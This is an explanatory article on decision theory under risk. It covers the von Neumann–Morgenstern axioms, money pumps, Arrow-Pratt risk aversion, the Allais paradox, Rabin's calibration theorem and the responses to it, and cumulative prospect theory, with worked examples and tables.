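# Attitudes to risk, bounded utility and the alternatives to maximizing expected utility

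## What does expected utility theory say about risk?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Its standard answer, expected utility theory, is that the agent should assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weight each number by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Levin's *Choice under Uncertainty* (2006) traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in the 18th century and its modern form to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it more or less as a side note to their book on game theory. It is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, but it has persistent critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for it: aversion to risk, infinite or unbounded value, goods that an agent cannot compare,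 and probabilities without a precise value.

A gamble, which economists also call a lottery or a prospect, is an option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities. Take one that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.2 and $300 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is the probability-weighted average of the payments, which is 50 + 40 + 90 = $180. Its expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over the utilities of the payments instead of the payments themselves:

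EU = 0.5 × u($100) + 0.2 × u($200) + 0.3 × u($300)

Here u is the agent's utility function. The two averages rank all gambles alike if u rises in a straight line with money, but they can rank gambles differently if u is curved. The theory accounts for attitudes to risk entirely through this curvature.

### The axioms and the theorem

Why should anyone average utilities, and where do the numbers come from? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered both questions by starting from preferences between gambles. They set out conditions, or axioms, that the preferences of a rational agent should meet. In the usual modern version there are four:

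- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is preferred to B, then mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion keeps that preference.

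Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible. In Levin's example, the best outcome is getting $10, the middle one is getting nothing and the worst is death. Continuity then requires a person to accept some small enough chance of death in order to get $10. Many people say that no chance is small enough, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

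Independence is the axiom that restricts preferences most, and it draws most of the criticism. It requires someone who prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $120 or nothing to also prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a 10% chance of playing that coin flip. No such rule holds for ordinary goods, because having one thing can change how much a person wants another. The argument for applying it to gambles is that a person gets only one of the possible outcomes. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds an assumption that textbooks often leave unstated, that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. Winning a prize for tossing three heads in a row is then worth as much to the agent as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, and gambling has no value to the agent in itself.

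Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average ranks all gambles as the agent does. The proof constructs this function from the best and worst gambles. By Continuity, any other gamble p is as good as some mixture that gives the best with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ, and by Independence there is only one such λ. The utility of p is defined as this λ. If p is mixed with another gamble q, Independence allows each to be replaced by its equivalent mixture of best and worst, so the utility of the whole is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of p and q. The theorem needs further assumptions to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, some of which have no finite expected value.

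The construction also shows what the numbers mean. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, because the theorem leaves only the zero point and the unit open to choice. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, so comparisons between differences are meaningful. It is not meaningful to say that Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam, or that Cardiff is better for one traveller than for another.

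The theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who have only their own degrees of belief, and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. Under the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to Independence, an agent choosing between two options should ignore any event in which both give the same result.

### Money pumps

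One popular defence of the axioms is that breaking them costs money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a candidate whom a dean has offered a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has less prestige for only slightly more pay, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the gap in pay between those two is large. The candidate pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The candidate now has the original offer again but is $60 poorer.

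That is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for sure or with an option plainly inferior to another it could have had. The simple version fails against a candidate who knows what the dean will offer. Such a candidate can see that accepting the associate post leads to buying back the full professorship, and will stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson solves this problem by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a fee to let the candidate keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. At the last offer, the candidate would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Foreseeing this, the candidate would take the associate post at the second offer, and foreseeing that, would pay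 the fee at the first, even though refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and something just short of one for Continuity. Not everyone accepts these arguments. An agent can escape the pump by making a plan at the outset and sticking to it, whatever it would prefer later, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational.

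### Concave utility and the certainty equivalent

Economists call an agent risk-averse about money if it always prefers getting a gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble. In expected utility theory, an agent is risk-averse exactly when its utility is concave in money, so that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.

An agent is offered a 50/50 bet on $100 or nothing, which has an expected value of $50. If the agent's utility for a prize is the square root of its dollar amount, winning has utility 10 and losing has utility 0, so the bet has an expected utility of 5. A sure $25 also has utility 5, so the agent finds it as good as the bet. This amount is the bet's certainty equivalent, and the agent would give up as much as $25 of expected value to avoid the risk. With a linear utility function the certainty equivalent would be $50, and with a convex one,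 where each dollar adds more utility than the last, it would be more than $50.

As Stefánsson stresses, an expected utility maximizer is always risk-neutral in utility. For example, it finds a gamble with an expected utility of 5 and a sure outcome of utility 5 equally good. It can still be risk-averse or risk-seeking about money, or switch from one to the other as the stakes grow.

To compare agents one needs a measure of how sharply utility bends. The second derivative u″ alone will not do, since it changes with the arbitrary unit of utility. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt divided it by the slope:

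A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

This is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion at wealth x. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a 1964 paper reprinted in Pratt (2013), relates the coefficient to the premium a person would pay to insure against a risk. For a small bet, that premium is roughly half the coefficient times the variance of the bet. Pratt also proved that one agent's coefficient is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth if and only if the first agent's certainty equivalent for every gamble is at least as low as the second's.

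Two families of utility function come up often. Constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, is the function u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), whose coefficient A(x) is α at every level of wealth. An agent with this function will pay the same number of dollars to avoid a given bet whether it is rich or poor. Constant relative risk aversion instead holds x × A(x) fixed at a number γ. Its utility function is the power function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ is 1, and an agent with this function will pay the same share of its wealth to avoid a bet on a given share of its wealth. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), an investor with CARA keeps the same amount in the risky asset as wealth grows, while one with constant relative risk aversion keeps the same proportion of wealth in it.

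The table applies four such functions to the bet on $100 or nothing, with u now taken over the agent's total wealth.

| Utility of wealth x | A(x) | Limit above | Limit below (x above 0) | Certainty equivalent at wealth $100 | At wealth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (power, γ = ½) | 1/(2x) | none | 0 | $45.71 | $49.94 |
| log x (γ = 1) | 1/x | none | none | $41.42 | $49.88 |
| −1/x (power, γ = 2) | 2/x | 0 | none | $33.33 | $49.75 |
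| 1 − e^(−0.01x) (CARA) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | $37.99 | $37.99 |

The column of upper limits matters when the prizes are large. The logarithm and the power functions with γ below 1 have no upper limit, so a large enough prize can make up for any odds. CARA and the power functions with γ above 1 do have one. If the $100 in the bet were replaced by a million dollars, or any other sum, the CARA agent in the table would still value the coin flip at no more than $69.32. However, CARA has no lower limit if debts can grow without end.

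### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons between gambles do not depend on the curvature of the utility function. Gamble A first-order stochastically dominates gamble B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some level A is more likely. For example, A dominates B if A pays nothing with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.3 and $100 with probability 0.5, while B pays the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

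| Chance of getting | Gamble A | Gamble B | A sure $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least $0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at least $50 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| at least $100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

A dominates B because no entry in A's column is lower than B's and two are higher. Neither gamble dominates the sure $50 or is dominated by it, because the sure $50 is more likely to pay at least $50 but less likely to pay at least $100.

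Every expected utility maximizer who prefers more money to less prefers A to B. Both gambles guarantee at least u($0). A adds the step from u($0) to u($50) with probability 0.8 and the step from u($50) to u($100) with probability 0.5, while B adds the same two steps with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Both steps are positive, so A has the higher expected utility whatever their sizes. Dominance concerns only probabilities, so if separate draws settle the two gambles, B may still pay more than A.

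### The Allais choices

If dominance gives a ranking that every increasing utility function shares, the economist Maurice Allais found in 1953 a pattern of choice that no utility function can produce. The first choice is between these two options:

- 1A: $1 million for sure.
- 1B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

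- 2A: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose 1A and 2B. In the first choice, they will not risk a certain million to raise their expected winnings a bit. In the second, they will most likely get nothing either way, so they are willing to accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

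Now suppose that some utility function u fits both choices. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

and taking 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

and taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

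The two results contradict each other whatever the shape of u, so making u more concave does not reconcile them. If $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of $5 million is below 1.1, and the second implies that it is above 1.1.

A draw from 100 numbered tickets shows which axiom gives way.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
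| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Independence and Savage's sure-thing principle therefore each imply that anyone who takes 1A should also take 2A.

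Briggs (2015), in a review of Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, distinguishes three responses. The first is to change the theory, as Buchak does with risk-weighted expected utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its place in the ranking from worst to best. The second is to call the choices mistaken, as Savage did. Stefánsson recounts that Savage first made the common choices himself, then thought it over and switched. The third is to redescribe the outcomes, so that drawing ticket 100 after choosing 1B gives nothing plus the regret of having passed up a certain million. The two choices then no longer involve the same outcomes, and the contradiction disappears.

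## Is risk aversion only the diminishing value of money?

Expected utility theory represents an agent's risk aversion about money with a concave utility function. Depending on what utility measures, this may or may not mean that the agent avoids risk because extra money matters less and less to it.

### Two views of utility

One view is that a utility function only summarizes an agent's preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction fits this view well, since it derives utilities from those preferences alone. Concave utility and risk aversion are then the same thing, so neither can explain the other. The rival view is that utility measures how much the agent wants each outcome. People want things whether or not they ever gamble, so a person could value every dollar equally and still dislike risk.

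Suppose someone takes a sure $50 over a coin flip for $120 or nothing. If utility only summarizes preferences, the choice means that the first $50 adds more utility than the next $70, and there is no further question about why. If utility measures desire, the choice could have two different causes. The first $50 might matter more to the person than the next $70, because they are $50 short on rent. Or every dollar might matter equally, and the person might want to be sure of getting something. On this reading, expected utility theory allows for the first cause but not the second.

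Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows for that wish. In a passage quoted in Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that how much an agent values each end does not settle what the agent should do. The agent must also decide whether to give priority to a guaranteed good or to a chance of something much better. Someone who thinks that utility only summarizes preferences can reply that this decision already shows up in the agent's choices, and therefore in the utility curve. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that a single curve can fit all of a sensible person's choices. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem that puts this assumption in doubt. The theorem's premises concern only choices, so it applies on either view of utility.

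### Rabin's calibration theorem

Suppose an agent has a concave utility function over its total wealth and, at every level of wealth, refuses a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. This looks like ordinary caution, but Rabin proved that such an agent must also refuse every 50/50 bet to lose $1,000, however large the prize.

Refusing the small bet at wealth w means that the possible gain adds no more utility than the possible loss takes away:

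u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

The left side is 110 times the average marginal utility (utility per dollar) over the $110 above w. The right side is 100 times the average over the $100 below w. The average above w is therefore at most 100/110, or 10/11, of the average below it. Because u is concave, the average over the $110 below w is at least as high as the average over the $100 below w. So each $110 step is worth at most 10/11 of the one below it.

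The agent refuses the bet at every wealth level, so this holds for one step after another. Let a be the average marginal utility over the first $110 that the agent could gain. That step is worth 110a, the next at most 10/11 of that, and so on. Even infinitely many steps are together worth at most

110a × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 110a × 11 = 1,210a.

Going down, each step is worth at least 11/10 of the step above it. A loss of $990 takes away nine steps and costs at least

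110a × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹) ≈ 1,643a.

| Amount | The most that gaining it can add | The least that losing it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 110a | 121a |
| $440 | 384a | 562a |
| $880 | 646a | 1,384a |
| $990 | 697a | 1,643a |
| Any amount, however large | 1,210a | no limit |

A 50/50 bet is worth taking only if the gain would raise the agent's utility by more than the loss would lower it. Losing $880 would lower it by more than any gain could raise it, so the agent will not risk $1,000 even to win $1 billion.

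Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) meet the premise exactly, because their choices between bets do not depend on wealth. To refuse the small bet, such an agent needs a coefficient α of at least about 0.00091. With that coefficient, it refuses every 50/50 bet in which it could lose more than about $763.

One can accept the theorem and still keep expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, point out that, for normative purposes, the theorem suggests that people should be close to risk-neutral about money when the stakes are small. On this reading, people who refuse the small bet are making a mistake. But then the theory does not describe the many people who refuse it, and anyone who thinks refusing is reasonable has to explain it by something other than the curvature of u. Defenders of the theory have mostly disputed the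 theorem's premises instead.

### Do people refuse the bet at every level of wealth?

Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, note that an agent who refuses a bet at every wealth level in a range must have at least a certain degree of risk aversion. They compare this minimum with estimates of how risk-averse people are, and conclude that the absurd results arise only at levels of risk aversion that people do not have.

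The power functions, which have constant relative risk aversion γ, illustrate this. An agent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) refuses the small bet only while its wealth is below $1,100. With γ = 2 the limit is $2,200, and in general it is roughly $1,100 times γ. To refuse the bet at a wealth of $300,000, an agent would need a γ of about 270. An agent with a moderate γ starts to accept the bet as it gets richer, so Rabin's theorem does not apply to it.

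Rabin also gave a version of his result for limited ranges of wealth. An agent that refuses the small bet at all wealth levels below $300,000 will, at $290,000, refuse a 50/50 bet to lose $2,000 or gain $12 million. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, found that much shorter ranges are enough. If the agent refuses the small bet at every level from its present wealth to $20,000 above it, it also refuses a 50/50 bet to lose $3,450 or gain $10 million. It would not pay even four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100. An agent that refuses the small bet over the $30,000 below its present wealth also refuses a bet that wins $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000.

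A shorter range makes the premise easier to believe, but it does not lower the γ that a fairly rich agent would need, which is still about 270 at $300,000. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano's argument therefore depends on whether people who are far from poor accept the bet, and there is some direct evidence that they do not.

James Cox and three co-authors published that evidence in 2013, and Bleichrodt and colleagues summarize it. The experimenters asked 41 German students to choose between a sure sum and a 50/50 chance of €100 less or €110 more than that sum. They used six sums between €3,000 and €110,000, and an arrangement with a casino gave each choice a small chance of being played for real money. A majority took the sure money at every sum. Most of a group of 30 Indian students likewise refused to risk 20 rupees for a gain of 30, at sums from 100 to 6,000 rupees, when 50 rupees was a day's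 pay. The students had not become richer, but their choices follow the pattern that Rabin assumed.

Armendt objects on different grounds. An economist who models a whole market may want one curve that fits people at many levels of wealth, but a theory of rational choice concerns one person at one time. The premise then becomes a claim about what that person now prefers for situations in which they would be much richer or poorer. Armendt might refuse the small bet today but would take it with an extra $100,000, and thinks that many people's preferences violate the premise in this way. This limits the theorem, though by less than it seems to. Safra and Segal calculate that someone who keeps refusing for the first $20,000 of that extra money already has absurd preferences about large bets, so a person would have to start accepting the small bet before that point to avoid them.

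### Must utility depend on total wealth?

The derivation uses one function u for all levels of wealth, so a refusal at $50,000 and a refusal at $60,000 restrict the same curve. Cox and Sadiraj argue in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that the axioms don't require this. The axioms concern preferences between gambles over prizes, and a prize can be either a level of total wealth or a change in it. Economists who study auctions routinely define utility on income, which is a change in wealth.

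If utility depends only on income, an agent that refuses a bet at one level of wealth will refuse it at every other, so the repeated refusals place no new restriction on its utility function. Cox and Sadiraj give an example in which an income of y dollars has utility y^0.9 if y is at least 1 and 0.9y + 0.1 if it is less. Whatever its wealth, the agent refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, because it would require a gain of at least $149. But it will risk $1,680 to gain $3,412, which is a sensible choice. Cox and Sadiraj also propose a utility function that takes initial wealth and income as separate inputs, so that an agent's attitude to risk can still vary with its wealth.

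This preserves the axioms but somewhat weakens the idea of rational choice behind them. An agent that cares about income itself can rank the same final amounts of money differently depending on the starting point from which it measures income. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their model does not rule out some anomalies of this kind, and they leave aside whether a money pump could exploit them.

They also show that a slightly different pattern of caution has implausible consequences under the income model too. Suppose that, for every x above $100, an agent prefers a sure gain of x to a 50/50 chance of x − 100 or x + 110. Then it also prefers a sure $6,000 to a 50/50 chance of $4,000 or any prize, however large, whether its utility depends on wealth, income or both. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, cannot explain this caution because all the outcomes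 are gains.

Cox and Sadiraj left open whether people show this pattern. Cox's group later collected the German students' choices, which fit it for sums of €3,000 and more. That counts against the income model unless the students regarded the sure sum as already theirs and saw the lower payment as a loss.

### Calibration against rival theories

Giving up the Independence axiom does not necessarily avoid Rabin's problem. Safra and Segal studied rival theories that, like the standard version of expected utility, evaluate gambles by final wealth. If such a theory is smooth enough, then close to any one gamble it ranks options almost as expected utility would with some particular utility function, called the local utility. Each gamble has its own local utility, so refusals at different wealth levels no longer restrict a single curve. Safra and Segal link the local utilities by assuming that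 they change in a regular way, for example that they become no less risk-averse as the gamble improves. Rabin's problem then arises in almost the same form. It affects many theories that satisfy betweenness, the condition that a random mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both.

This version does not apply to rank-dependent theories, such as Buchak's. Suppose that an agent values every dollar equally but gives the better half of a coin flip a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5. The agent values the small bet at the worst result, −$100, plus 0.45 times the $210 between the two results, which comes to −$5.50, and so refuses it. Any weight below 10/21 (about 0.476) would lead to the same refusal. Yet the agent with a weight of 0.45 will risk $1,000 on a coin flip for any gain above about $1,222. Armendt counts Rabin's theorem among the motivations for risk-weighted theory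 because weights, unlike the curvature of utility, can explain refusing the small bet without implying implausible refusals of large ones.

Changing the weights does not remove another difficulty. People who consider a small bet usually face other risks as well, to their income, their house or their savings. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) proved in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that, with plausible amounts of such background risk, no theory can describe people who are averse to small risks, respect stochastic dominance and take the background risk into account.

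The reason is that a large uncertainty can swamp a small one. Suppose an agent's wealth already varies with a standard deviation of $1,600, following a bell-like curve with exponential tails on both sides, and the agent is offered an independent 50/50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Taking the bet makes the agent more likely to end up above any given level of wealth. Taking it therefore dominates refusing it, and any agent that respects dominance and judges the bet by its total wealth must accept, however it weighs probabilities.

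Mu and colleagues' result covers rank-dependent theories as well as expected utility. A person who refuses the small bet must therefore either choose a dominated option or judge the bet in isolation. Judging bets in isolation seems to be common. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, combined experimental choices by farmers in Paraguay with survey data on their income, and found that the farmers ignored wealth and future income when judging a bet.

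### An experiment on the causes

Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of the refusal: the curvature of utility, the weighting of probabilities, and the point from which people count gains and losses. Their subjects were 77 students in Rotterdam, most of whom studied finance. Each received €10 for taking part. In each of the four sessions, two students played one of their choices for real, and any losses came out of their €10.

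The students first decided whether to accept a 50/50 bet to gain €11 or lose €10. The experimenters then adjusted the probability of winning to cancel each student's weighting of probabilities. In a rank-dependent theory, the adjusted probability is the one to which the student gives a weight of one half, which averaged 0.63. In prospect theory, which weights the probabilities of gains and losses separately, it is the one at which the gain and the loss get equal weight, which averaged 0.52.

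The last two choices offered the same final amounts in different words. In one, the student would get €11 extra and then choose between nothing more and a bet on €11 or −€10. In the other, the student would get €1 extra and then choose between a sure €10 and a bet on €21 or nothing. Either way, the safe option left the student with €11 and the bet with €22 or €1. The probability of winning was again the student's own, 0.52 on average.

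| Choice | Share taking the safe option |
|---|---|
| Gain €11 or lose €10, 50/50 | 88% |
| The same bet, adjusted for rank-dependent weighting | 74% |
| The same bet, adjusted for prospect theory's weighting | 87% |
| €11 extra, then nothing or the bet on €11 or −€10 | 78% |
| €1 extra, then a sure €10 or the bet on €21 or nothing | 62% |

The students' utility was close to linear over these amounts, so curvature had no measurable effect. Rank-dependent weighting does not explain most of the refusals. About three-quarters of the students still turned down the bet at a 63% chance of winning, where its expected value is more than €3. After the adjustment that fits prospect theory, almost the same share refused as at the start. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. Their measurements, in which losses counted about twice as much as gains,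 support this.

The direct test is less decisive. Changing the wording reduced the share of students who took the safe option from 78% to 62%. This is hard to explain with any theory based only on final wealth, but the difference is modest (p = 0.04). Most students still took the safe option when the choice involved no loss, but with 77 students, 62% is not clearly above half (p = 0.08), so the experiment leaves uncertain how much caution remains without losses.

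If people refuse small bets because of loss aversion, those refusals give Buchak's theory less support than they first seemed to. Her risk-weighted theory, like the standard version of expected utility, does not distinguish gains from losses. Bleichrodt and colleagues note wide though not universal agreement that it is irrational to let a choice depend on how the same outcomes are described. Armendt is more cautious. He considers some ways of choosing the reference point for gains and losses plainly arbitrary, but says that a strategy has to start somewhere and a rational person might care where it starts.

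## How do people weigh probabilities when they choose between gambles?

Prospect theory, a description of human choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, covers how people weigh probabilities as well as loss aversion. Expected utility theory counts every percentage point of probability the same. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found that people underweight probable outcomes compared with certain ones. Their theory therefore replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is moderate or large.

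### From single probabilities to ranks

The simplest way to do this is to apply a weighting function w to the probability of each outcome, multiply by the outcome's value and add up the results. But this can favour a dominated option. Take a person who values every dollar equally and gives a probability of 0.1 a weight of 0.186 and a probability of 0.2 a weight of 0.261, and offer this person two gambles:

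- A: a 20% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing.
- B: a 10% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $99, and otherwise nothing.

Gamble A offers a 20% chance of $100, while gamble B offers a 10% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $99. A dominates B, yet a formula that weights each outcome's probability separately gives A a value of 0.261 × 100 = 26.1 and B a value of 0.186 × 100 + 0.186 × 99 = 37.0. B's value is higher because splitting the 20% chance into two 10% chances raises its total weight from 0.261 to 0.372, which far more than offsets the missing dollar.

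In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky avoided the problem by assuming that people discard plainly dominated options before evaluating the rest. Some theorists criticized this assumption, and the formula was hard to extend to gambles with many outcomes. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) credit the economist John Quiggin with a better solution, published in 1982, which transforms the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one. For gamble B, one ranks the outcomes from best to worst and applies w to the chance of getting each outcome or a better one. An outcome's weight is then its transformed chance minus that of the next better outcome.

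| Outcome of B | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Transformed chance | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| $99 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.261 | 0.075 |
| $0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.739 |

B is now worth 0.186 × 100 + 0.075 × 99 = 26.0, slightly less than A. The two prizes in B are equally likely but have different weights because they differ in rank.

The rank-dependent version respects dominance for every gamble, as long as w never falls as probability rises. B's value can also be written as 0.261 × 99 + 0.186 × 1. The first term is the step from $0 to $99 times the transformed chance of winning at least $99, and the second is the step from $99 to $100 times the transformed chance of winning $100. The earlier argument that expected utility respects dominance therefore still applies, with w(p) in place of p. Respecting dominance is a weakness in a descriptive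 theory, however, because people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see, and the rank-dependent version cannot explain why.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman built Quiggin's idea into a new version of their theory, called cumulative prospect theory. It divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, a person represents the options as gains and losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. There is no formal theory of how people do this. In the valuation phase, the person gives each gain or loss x a value v(x). With the median estimates from the 1992 experiment, the value function is

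v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, so the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses. The factor 2.25 is the coefficient of loss aversion, which means a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

The weighting function is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

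where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With c = 1, weights would equal probabilities. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0541, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.0903, so the weight is 0.0603/1.0903, or about 0.055.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
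| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The figures for 1% and 99% are the least certain. Tversky and Kahneman found that the formula fits well between 5% and 95%, but they noted that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it.

The weighting function is steepest near probabilities of 0 and 1. Raising the chance of a gain from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. No utilities fit the Allais choices under expected utility theory, but with these weights the choices fit if the utility of $5 million is between about 1.05 and 1.47 times that of $1 million.

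The theory ranks gains from the best outcome down and losses from the worst outcome up. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die game in which a player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The weight of the $4 gain is w(1/3) − w(1/6), the transformed chance of winning at least $4 minus that of winning more. The weight of the $3 loss is likewise the transformed chance of losing at least $3 minus that of losing more. The 1992 estimates give these results:

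| Outcome | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4. A person with these parameters would pay up to 60 cents to get out of the game, even though it pays 50 cents on average. The weights add up to 0.87 because gains and losses have separate weighting functions. Weights have to sum to 1 only when a gamble's outcomes are all gains or all losses.

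### The fourfold pattern

In this model, a gamble that yields a gain or loss x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a certainty equivalent of x × w(p)^(1/0.88). The loss aversion coefficient cancels out because it applies equally to the gamble and to a sure loss. The next table compares the formula with the median answers in the 1992 experiment.

| Gamble | Expected value | Formula | Median answer | Attitude to risk |
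|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 | seeking |
| 95% chance of gaining $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 | averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 | seeking |

The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes results from the curvature of the value function and the weighting of probabilities. Curvature alone would make people risk-averse for all gains and risk-seeking for all losses. Underweighting high probabilities strengthens both tendencies, because it makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening. Overweighting low probabilities has the opposite effect and is strong enough to make people risk-seeking for unlikely gains and risk-averse for unlikely losses.

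The pattern explains why one person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Under the 1992 estimates, a person would pay up to about $2.55 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, although the expected loss is only $1. The same person would pay up to about $1.55 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, even if the price counts as a loss. A concave utility function explains why the person buys insurance, but not why they buy the ticket.

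### The evidence

The 1992 estimates come from only 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, each chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, for a flat fee of $25. For gains, 78% of their choices were risk-seeking when the probability was at most 10%, compared with 10% when it was at least 50%. For losses, the shares were 20% and 87%. Individually, 22 of the 25 students showed the whole pattern.

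The same students showed loss aversion. They wanted a median gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. In another task, they found a coin flip for losing $20 or winning $50 as good as one for losing $50 or winning $112, so they wanted an extra $62 to make up for a loss that was $30 larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the three fixed amounts (all but the $112), so that every outcome was a gain, the students wanted only an extra $29 to make up for the same $30 difference. A rank-dependent theory without a reference point cannot explain why they wanted less.

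Small samples were normal in this research. The 1979 paper, for example, put each question to between 64 and 141 students and university staff. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 1979 paper's 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Of the 13 contrasts between questions that had supported the theory, 12 appeared again in the pooled data. Within single countries, 81% of the effects were significant in the original direction, although 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

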